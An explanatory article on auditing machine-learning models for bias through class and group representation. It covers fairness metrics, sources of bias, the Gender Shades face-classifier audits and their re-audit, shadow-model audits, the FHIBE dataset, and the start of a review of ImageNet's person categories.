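# Detecting Bias in Machine-Learning Models by Auditing Class Representation, and the Limits of Such Audits

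## What class representation is, and how an audit measures it

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care, and they can serve some groups of people worse than others without anyone intending it. An audit is a systematic check of such a system against criteria set beforehand. One common kind examines representation, which means how many examples there are of each category and each group of people, and how those examples show them. Auditors count people and labels in the data used to build the model, compare the model's results for different groups, or study its internal calculations. Legislators increasingly require such work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven laws, directives and bills that call for audits or assessments of automated systems, including the European Union's AI Act and New York City's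 rule that an independent auditor must test hiring software for bias every year.

### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into categories. Developers collect the examples as pairs (x, y), where x holds the features of a case (the words of a résumé, the pixels of a photograph) and y is a label, the answer somebody recorded as correct. A training procedure then adjusts the model so that its answers match as many of the labels as possible. The finished model often returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

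This procedure cannot distinguish a true label from a wrong one. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give the example of a résumé scorer trained on a biased hiring manager's past scores. The model counts as accurate when it agrees with the manager, and better training brings it closer to the manager's scores.

A model's classes are the categories it sorts its inputs into, such as "nurse", "malignant" or "invite to interview". A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as sex, age or skin tone. Occasionally a group is also a class, as in the commercial face classifiers tested in the Gender Shades study, which sorted portraits into female and male. Usually the two are separate and are counted separately, so a dataset can have balanced classes but unbalanced groups. For example, in a set of 10,000 photographs of moles, half could be labelled "malignant" and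 half "benign", while 9,800 show light skin.

Groups also overlap, so an audit that counts each group separately can miss discrimination against people who belong to more than one. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so only a count of Black women would have exposed the problem.

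### Three places to look

An auditor can inspect the training data (a data audit), test what the model returns for each group (an output audit), or examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer (an internal audit). Each needs a different kind of access from the developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the usual terms for these. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and read the outputs, which is enough for an output audit. An internal audit needs white-box access, which includes the weights and activations, or at least an arrangement that lets the auditor run any analysis without copying the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. A data audit needs outside-the-box access, which covers training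 data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

A data audit can find problems before anyone trains a model, but it can't show how a model will behave. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can yield models that differ in fairness as well as accuracy, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and settings the developer picks. They conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it lets them test the actual system that people will face. They compare this to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart.

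Casper and colleagues object that this minimum is far from rigorous. A system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's outputs on just the cases they cover.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tasks in mind. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps with each task. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups' average predictions, then trained a second network to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. Letting this simulated auditor see inside the classifiers cut its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network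 was reasonably large. These were toy classifiers with five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial product, but the explanation probably will. A gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

In a separate test, Goyal and colleagues examined whether auditors could catch a dishonest developer who sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor with only the yes-or-no answers spotted the swaps no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the model's internals helped most. So an output audit can measure a gap well as long as the answers come from the model the company actually uses. Measuring the gap does not establish what the model bases its decisions on, which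 is one reason to examine the internals.

Documentation can stand in for some of this access. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the creators of every dataset write down why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. If the dataset is a sample, they would also describe the larger set it came from, whether the sample is representative of that set, and how they verified this. They would list which subpopulations the dataset identifies and how these are distributed. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a companion document for models, the model card, which describes in a page or two what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, and how well it performs for each group and for combinations of groups.

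Both formats depend on the people who fill them in. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is no proof of a dataset's composition, and according to the model card template, details of the training data may be impossible to provide. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that public dataset documentation is most complete on how to use the data and least complete on how the creators collected and processed it, which is where an auditor would look for the origin of a skew. According to *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, evaluations tend to give one aggregate figure for a whole test set, which can't reveal a gap between groups. For example, if a model is right for 95% of a group of 900 and 60% of a group of 100, the card will show an accuracy of 91.5%.

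### Representative of whom?

An auditor who has counted the people in a dataset still needs something to compare the count with. Write n for the number of records in the dataset and n_g for those from group g, and write N and N_g for the same counts in a reference population. Then:

share of g in the data = n_g / n

representation ratio of g = (n_g / n) ÷ (N_g / N)

A ratio below 1 means under-representation. If 100 of 1,000 records in a hiring dataset come from group B, and B made up 10% of the firm's past applicants, the ratio against that population is 1. If B makes up 25% of the city's workforce, the same dataset has a ratio of 0.4 against the workforce. The claim that data are "representative" is therefore meaningless until someone names the reference population, and Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, argue that the choice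 of population is crucial and far from obvious. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show a sample to be representative of a population whose distribution is unknown, which is a problem for anyone who trains on images from the web.

Even when the population is named, "representative" can mean two things, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) contrast in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. A sample can be a miniature, with every group in its true proportion, or it can offer coverage, with enough members of every relevant group, whatever their proportion (they compare this to Noah's Ark). A miniature may give poor coverage of small groups. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, consider a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A flawless random sample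 of 1,000 contains about 50 pregnant people, and a model may still do badly on pregnancy because it had so few cases to learn from. Deliberately over-sampling pregnant people improves coverage, but the sample then no longer matches the population's proportions.

Data can also match their population perfectly and still record the results of an injustice, an objection that no count can answer. Chasalow and Levy recall American life insurers of the 1880s, who charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit and defended this with census figures on mortality. Black activists and their allies answered that figures from the era of slavery could not represent a free future, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures were.

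### The basic measures

In the standard notation for outputs, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if, for example, the person is qualified or will repay the loan), and Ŷ is the model's answer (1 for yes). Pr means probability, and a vertical bar means "among those for whom".

The simplest comparison is between selection rates, the share of each group that gets a yes:

selection rate of g = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = g)

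difference in selection rates = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

If the difference is zero, the model satisfies demographic parity, also known as statistical parity. Some auditors instead use the ratio of the two rates and treat a value of 0.8 or below as a warning sign, based on the "80% rule" in American discrimination law.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, restate two faults in demographic parity as a standard of fairness. It allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match, and this can happen by accident when there is little training data on one group. It also forbids a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed a comparison among only those people who deserve a yes:

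true positive rate of g = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g)

equal opportunity difference = true positive rate of b − true positive rate of a

Zero means that a qualified person has the same chance of a positive prediction in either group. A perfect model always scores zero, since its true positive rate is 1 in both groups.

To compare selection rates, an auditor only needs to know who was selected. True positive rates are the better measure, but they also require knowing Y, in this case who was qualified. Often nobody can establish that. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Both measures also require each person's group, which many organisations don't record. Cen and Alur explain that New York City's rule on hiring software bars auditors from inferring missing race or sex data, so they have to leave people with no recorded group out of the analysis.

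Small samples also make gaps hard to measure. Suppose the true selection rates of two groups are 50% and 40%, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a measured gap from −4 to 24 points would be unsurprising. To compare true positive rates, the auditor can use only the qualified people. If they make up half of each sample, the standard error grows to about 10 points for rates of the same size.

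*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) treats the audit as a statistical test. A regulator sets a tolerance δ for the gap between groups, and the auditor queries the model one case at a time until the evidence favours a gap of at most δ or a gap above it, or until the query budget runs out. Equal opportunity audits needed considerably more data than audits of selection rates. When a model's true gap was close to the tolerance, the budget often ran out first, leaving an inconclusive result that is easy to mistake for a pass.

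### Where the bias comes from

A gap between groups can have several origins, and they call for different remedies.

One cause of bias is having too few examples of a group. Training minimises mistakes over the whole dataset, so a rule that works for 900 people and fails for 100 can still have a low overall error. *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023) separates two versions of this problem. A dataset may be too small overall, with every group in its proper proportion, or the proportions themselves may be wrong. The paper defines the effect of wrong proportions as the gap between groups in a model trained on the actual mix, minus the gap in a model trained on the same number of records in the population's mix. A result of zero means the proportions did not contribute to the gap.

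A dataset can also contain many people from a group but pair them with a skewed set of labels. For example, half the people in an image collection may be women, with nearly all of them in pictures labeled "nurse" and hardly any in pictures labeled "engineer". This is association bias, and counting women will not detect it. In Blum and Stangl's model of it, positive examples from group B go missing from the data while negative ones stay. Of 300 applicants from B with promising features, 200 might be qualified. If only a third of the qualified ones reach the dataset, it holds about 67 positive examples and 100 negative ones, so the rule that makes the fewest errors on this data rejects every applicant from B with those features.

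Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, give a formula for distortions like this. If P is the true chance of an outcome for people with certain features, and skewed sampling multiplies its odds by Δ, then the data will show a chance of

ΔP / (ΔP + 1 − P)

With a true chance of 20% and Δ = 2, the rate in the data is 33%, and a well-trained model will predict that rate. One example is arrests for marijuana possession in the United States, which fell far more heavily on Black people although rates of use were similar. Having fewer records for a group doesn't cause this bias if the relation between features and outcomes is the same. An auditor can detect the bias by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes from an undistorted source, if one exists.

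Label bias occurs when the data includes the right people but some of their labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl also model this, giving each truly positive member of group B a fixed probability of being labeled negative while group A's labels are correct. An audit that only counts people won't detect this bias. Counting labels will show a difference between the groups, but such a difference may also exist when the labels are correct.

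The fourth item, proxies, is a channel through which the others act. A proxy is an input that indicates a person's group without naming it, such as a hobby on a résumé. Developers have often hoped to prevent discrimination by deleting the column for sex or race. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because a model can usually predict the missing column from other features. If the labels are skewed against group B, a model with good enough proxies can reproduce that skew without any record of who belongs to B.

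Researchers have since run an experiment on seven datasets to compare the harm done by leaving people out of the data with the harm done by bad labels. Simple arithmetic shows why the two differ.

### 900 records and 100

Suppose a hiring dataset has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group is qualified. Past reviewers judged A correctly but marked a fifth of the qualified people in B as unqualified. An auditor notices the imbalance, so the developer collects 800 more records from B, labeled by the same reviewers.

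| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| Truly qualified | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Qualified, but marked unqualified | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Positive labels | 450 | 40 | 360 |
| Share with a positive label | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The head counts are now equal, but the gap in labels is still 10 percentage points. The new records have only added 80 more people with the wrong label. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* that extra records from an under-represented group can even widen a gap when they follow the same biased pattern.

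Suppose a model reproduces these labels exactly. It selects all 450 qualified people in A and 360 of the 450 in B. The true positive rates are 100% and 80%, so the equal opportunity difference is −20 points. But an auditor can calculate that figure only by knowing who was truly qualified. If the auditor treats the recorded labels as the truth, B has only 360 qualified people, the model selects all of them, and the equal opportunity difference is zero. The selection rates still differ by 10 points, but the developer can reply that B has fewer qualified applicants, and the auditor cannot refute this from the dataset.

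The example assumes that the model copies the reviewers' mistakes, which it may not do. Blum and Stangl show that if the mistakes fall at random, the best yes-or-no rule stays the same until wrong labels outnumber right ones. Where features identify qualified people perfectly, 80 of every 100 such people in B still have a positive label, so the rule with the fewest errors accepts all 100. The damage returns if the mistakes follow a pattern in the features, for instance if the reviewers marked down everyone from certain colleges, or if an employer uses the scores directly. A well-fitted model would score qualified people at 1.0 in A and 0.8 in B, so a shortlist of the top 450 would contain nobody from B. Weak features make the damage worse. If only 60 of every 100 applicants in B who look promising are qualified, mislabeling a fifth of those 60 leaves 48 positive labels against 52 negative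 ones, and the rule with the fewest errors rejects all 100.

A developer can sometimes repair this in training. One way is to choose the rule with the fewest errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl proved that this finds the correct rule, even when the developer measures both errors and equal opportunity against the bad labels, provided that both groups contain the same share of qualified people, the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough. A cruder repair is to count each of B's 360 positive records one and a half times, which gives B 540 positives and 540 negatives, the same even split as A. Both repairs require the developer to assume that the two groups are equally qualified, and the 1,800 records can't be used to check that. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from new reviewers who judge a sample of the applications without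 knowing each applicant's group.

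## Gender Shades: testing commercial face classifiers group by group

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial products that label a photographed face as female or male, without seeing the products' training data or code. Such products are easier to audit than hiring software, partly because the auditor can usually look up the right answer, whereas nobody may know which job applicants were qualified.

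Gender Shades grew out of an art project. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student there, was building a display that people controlled by moving their heads. Its commercial face-tracking software worked so unreliably on darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the display in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photos of herself to several face programs. Some detected no face, and the others got her sex wrong.

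### Why existing benchmarks hid the problem

Developers usually report a face system's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of labelled photographs. One leading benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photos that researchers had estimated to be 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One well-known system scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. Many benchmark builders gathered their photos with automatic face detectors, so their benchmarks left out any face the detectors missed.

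Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type in two newer benchmarks. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and only 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women, although its creators had wanted geographic diversity and avoided face detectors to limit bias. In Adience, a benchmark for classifying sex and age, 86.2% of people had lighter skin and 7.4% were darker-skinned women.

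Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations have skin colours near opposite ends of the human range. The sex labels were based on names, titles such as "Ms" and the photos. A surgical dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to rate skin from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because a rating made from a photograph can easily be one step off. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones.

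The sample was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. It was designed to cover these groups rather than match the makeup of any population.

### What the three classifiers got wrong

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The vendors have since replaced all the versions they tested. The error rates were:

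| Classifier, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" or "male" verdicts that are wrong. The totals only add up if the rate is the share of each subgroup's members that the classifier mislabelled, so that is how to read the table.)

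The Face++ results show why the subgroups matter. Its error rate was 16.5% on darker-skinned people and 4.7% on lighter-skinned people, but the whole gap came from women, since it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Among darker-skinned women, there was a further gradient by skin type. MIT Media Lab reported that two of the three systems were wrong about 47% of the time on women with the darkest skin, type VI, which is close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

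The same figures show how much a skewed benchmark can hide. Suppose IBM's classifier had made mistakes at these rates on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people. Its overall error rate would have been

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%

instead of 12.1%, mainly because IJB-A has so few darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality could not fully explain the gaps in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, with less variation in pose, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had portraits of comparable quality and members of every skin type. The same pattern appeared there, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on anyone else in the South African group. The researchers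 did not attribute the gaps to skin colour alone, since it may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the vendors' training data.

### How precise the error rates are

Each figure in the table is an estimate from a limited number of portraits. For an error rate p measured on n people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The smallest subgroup was darker-skinned women, with about 271 people. For IBM's 34.7% error rate, the formula gives a margin of 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 29.0% to 40.4%. For Microsoft's 20.8%, it runs from 16.0% to 25.6%. Both intervals are far above the error rates for lighter-skinned men, so chance can't explain the gap. But the intervals for IBM and Face++ overlap almost completely, so there is no point in ranking those two on darker-skinned women.

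For a group of 50 people and an error rate of 10%, the margin is 8.3 points either way, giving an interval from 1.7% to 18.3%. The formula is crude for samples this small. The Wilson interval, a better approximation, runs from about 4% to 21%. An auditor with these 50 people couldn't tell an excellent classifier from one that misclassifies a fifth of the group. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 860 people.

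Perfect scores need the same caution. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, and Microsoft's classifier got them all right. A classifier with a 10% error rate for this group would still have had a 6% chance of a perfect score.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and they treat the members of parliament as a random sample of everyone the software might be used on, which they are not. The portraits show cooperative people facing a camera in good light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photos.

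### The re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini reported repeating the test in August 2018. By then, all three companies had released new versions, and each had improved most on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for this group fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to about 4%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

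Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. These 2018 results were much like those of the three original companies in 2017.

The comparison suggests that being named in public made the difference, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. IBM's improvement may also have had another cause. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab around the time of publication that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper. If so, the work began well before IBM received the results.

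The re-audit has two limitations. It left out photos in which a classifier found no face, though some programs had first failed Buolamwini by not detecting hers. A vendor could also, in principle, tune its product to this one test. Raji and Buolamwini had not released the benchmark to any company, but the original paper contained enough information for a vendor to rebuild it.

IBM built a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit. Most of the difference seems to come from which answers each side counted. IBM included only answers in which its classifier was more than 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini used whichever label had the higher score, however unsure the classifier was. A customer who uses every answer would see an error rate closer to 17.0% for this group.

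### What the vendors changed

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark datasets, started collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, sex and age, and improved its classifier. Puri said that IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different, more robust neural network. Megvii, the company behind Face++, said very little, at least in English.

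Both companies that explained their improvements changed the data and the model at the same time. Neither published a version with only one of the changes or disclosed who was in the new training set. More balanced data probably accounts for much of the improvement, as the companies' own statements suggest. But we can't confirm that from the improvement alone, or tell how much of the old gap came from faces missing from the training data.

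The fix also applied to only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. When deciding whether two photos showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. These false matches matter most when police search for a suspect.

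### Inferring the training data from the outputs

A performance gap between groups is weak evidence that the vendor left people out of the training data. The gap can also come from the learning algorithm, the features the developer chose, or a task that really is harder for one group, and a vendor can always claim that the task is harder. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a test for under-representation that requires only querying the model.

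It exploits overfitting, the tendency of a model to be more accurate on cases that resemble its training examples. The auditor trains a comparison model, called a shadow model, on data with the right mix of groups. If the vendor trained only on men, the vendor's model should be slightly better than the shadow model on men and slightly worse on women. The procedure looks for this pattern:

1. The auditor decides what mix the vendor should have used, such as half women and half men, and collects data with that mix.
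2. The auditor trains two models on separate random samples of the data, using the vendor's learning algorithm. One is the shadow model and the other is a stand-in for the vendor's model.
3. The auditor queries both models with batches of cases and trains a simple classifier to guess, from a model's average accuracy on a batch, which of the two it came from. The auditor then measures how much more accurate these guesses are for one group than for the other.
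4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 many times. Both models have had the same mix of data, so any difference between the groups is chance. In the experiments, the threshold was the value that only 10% of these chance differences exceeded.
5. The auditor replaces the stand-in with the vendor's real model and repeats step 3. A difference above the threshold is evidence of under-representation.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why step 3 compares groups. Say that a model is right with probability π₁ on a case close to one of its training examples, and with a lower probability π₀ on any other case. For a given group, let f_v be the chance that a random case is close to the vendor's training data, and f_s the chance that it is close to the shadow model's. If the auditor is equally likely to be facing either model, and guesses "vendor" whenever the answer is correct, the guess is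 right with probability

½ + ½ (π₁ − π₀)(f_v − f_s)

When the vendor has left women out, f_v is above f_s for men and below it for women. If π₁ = 0.95, π₀ = 0.80, and f_v and f_s differ by 0.2 for each group, the guess is right 51.5% of the time for men and 48.5% for women. The average over everybody is no better than chance, but the gap between the groups reveals the omission. Because the gap is only 3 points, the auditor judges answers in batches. If the model doesn't overfit, π₁ equals π₀ and there is no gap to detect.

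To use the method, the auditor must also know the vendor's learning algorithm and its settings, and have labelled data from the population the model should serve. Juarez and colleagues suggest piecing together the technical details from patents, white papers and documentation. That would have been difficult with the 2017 face classifiers, whose vendors described their methods only vaguely. The audit method assumes that the vendor's data differs from the ideal only in how many people it has from each group. That assumption fails if the vendor's labels for one group are wrong, a problem the test wasn't designed to find.

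Juarez and colleagues report an AUC-ROC of 80–100%. AUC-ROC is the probability that the audit gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with skewed training data than to a randomly chosen model with the right mix. Guessing would give 50%, and an audit that separates the two kinds perfectly would give 100%.

The headline range applies only when one group is completely missing from the training data, and most real cases will be milder. For models that predict income from Californian census records, with a 50–50 mix of men and women as the standard, the results were:

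| Share of men in the training data | AUC-ROC of the shadow-model audit | AUC-ROC using the accuracy gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% | 11% |
| 80% | 71% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |

The method is useless at 60% men. The scores in the last column are even lower because these models were usually more accurate on women even when women were the minority, so inferring the underrepresented group from the accuracy gap would usually have given the wrong answer. However, the accuracy gap alone scored 99.6%, compared with 79.7% for the shadow-model audit, on models trained to classify sex using only the white faces in the UTKFace dataset.

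The audit flagged 80% of the models whose training data was 90% men, and it falsely flagged 10% of the balanced ones. If one commercial model in ten had a skew of that size, 100 audits would produce about 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones. Juarez and colleagues did not try to estimate how common such skews are. A positive result can therefore justify asking a vendor for its data, but the method shouldn't replace looking at the data.

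### FHIBE and later audits

Collecting more diverse faces raises the problem of consent. After the first audit, IBM built the Diversity in Faces dataset from photos on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in face recognition data. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe an alternative they built at Sony, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom gave informed consent, received payment and can withdraw their images at any time.

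The 2018 test set supported one task and two attributes, both judged by people other than those pictured. FHIBE's participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. The dataset supports eight tasks, from finding a face in a picture to checking whether two photos show the same person. It also records details such as hairstyle, headwear, pose, lighting and camera type, so an auditor can measure a gap between groups and look for factors that correlate with it.

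Some explanations for these gaps have little to do with the group itself. Face-detection models were more accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he". For one model, RetinaFace, an important factor was baldness, which makes a face harder to detect. Face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", which Xiang and colleagues traced to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. These explanations come from statistical associations in the images, so they are worth investigating but don't prove cause. Still, if hairstyle is the problem, a developer can make the model handle varied hairstyles and may not need to collect more faces from a particular group.

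Person-detection models did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier dataset. The results depended heavily on how much of the body was visible. For one widely used model, the differences by skin tone were no longer statistically significant among images showing most of the body. Two audits of the same model can therefore disagree about which group it fails because their photos show different amounts of the body.

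Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone yields 1,234 groups in FHIBE, with a median of only 9 images each. A model that fails on 10% of images has a 39% chance of making no errors on nine independent images. To find the groups that fared best and worst, Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people, and they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons to limit false findings due to chance. Overall, models did best on younger people, lighter skin and Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, darker skin and African ancestry, with many exceptions for particular models.

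Making the groups larger would be expensive. Sony collected 28,703 images to get its final 10,318, at a cost of about $308,500, plus about $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and the data platform. The images were also easier than those people post online, with subjects closer to the camera and nearer the centre, and models often scored better on them than on benchmarks taken from the web.

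Other recent work suggests that the benchmarks still have gaps. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a trained model to estimate skin tones in widely used face datasets on the Monk scale, which has ten tones where Fitzpatrick has six. The five darkest tones were scarce in all of the datasets, even FACET and FairFace, which were designed for testing fairness. The estimates depend on the model's accuracy, but the shortage is large enough that modest errors probably wouldn't reverse the finding.

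*CIFA* (2026) extends the subgroup approach to include the conditions in which a photo was taken. A model can look fair when an auditor compares demographic groups but still fail one of them in difficult conditions, so the method searches for the combination of group and conditions where the model performs worst. Each added condition divides the sample into smaller groups.

Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark of sex and ethnicity bias when such models decide whether two photos show the same person. *FairLens* (2026) examines a different failure, in which a model uses a photo of someone's face to make a judgement about hiring, law or health that the photo can't support. Buolamwini and Gebru could count mistakes because every portrait had a right answer. In the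 *FairLens* test, the model should decline to judge, because a face doesn't show whether someone should get a job.

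## ImageNet's categories of people: auditing and rebalancing a labelled dataset

ImageNet's training data is public, so researchers could inspect it directly, whereas the face-classifier auditors could only guess at what the vendors had trained on. ImageNet, begun in 2009, contains about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories, and much of modern image recognition was developed using it. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories chosen for a yearly competition, and only three of those are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). The full dataset had 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8% of the images. Yang, Qinami and colleagues audited these categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Two of the team, Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei, had helped create ImageNet.

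### Words, search results and votes

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy (a whippet is a dog, a dog is a mammal). Psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been compiling it by hand since 1985. Because WordNet records the English language, it includes insults and words for things no photograph can show, such as "philanthropist". The ImageNet team deleted entries whose definitions marked them as offensive or derogatory, but many other offensive entries remained.

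For each category, a program then sent the synonyms to several search engines, along with longer queries (such as "whippet dog") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Search engines of the time matched pictures mostly by their captions and tags, so the results depended on what people had chosen to photograph, post and write. Only about 10% of the results showed the intended category. Search engines also tend to return the most distinctive pictures, so for "Bahamian", ImageNet mainly collected pictures of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

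More than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked over 160 million candidate images. Each worker saw a category's definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on those that contained an example. A picture needed a convincing majority of votes to be accepted, and the threshold varied by category. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat.

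These workers could reject a label but not replace it, because they never saw the other categories. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had new workers choose among several plausible labels for each of 10,000 images from the competition subset. Objects from at least two categories appeared in 2,156 of the images, and in 650 of those, most workers picked a main object that didn't match ImageNet's label. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows something, which lets weak examples into the dataset.

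Checking images by eye may also have made each category more uniform. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt 915 of the competition categories from LAION-400M, a huge web collection, choosing images by their captions alone. In almost two-thirds of the categories, the new images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. The two sets came from different searches, which could explain some of the difference. But in a later test set built to replicate ImageNet's, the images that fewer workers had accepted were closer to the caption-selected ones, which suggests that workers' votes had favoured typical examples.

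### Which labels could stay

Yang and colleagues first asked twelve graduate students from their department to mark each category as offensive in any context, sensitive (likely to offend if misapplied) or safe, and to err on the side of caution. The students judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The sensitive ones included "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist".

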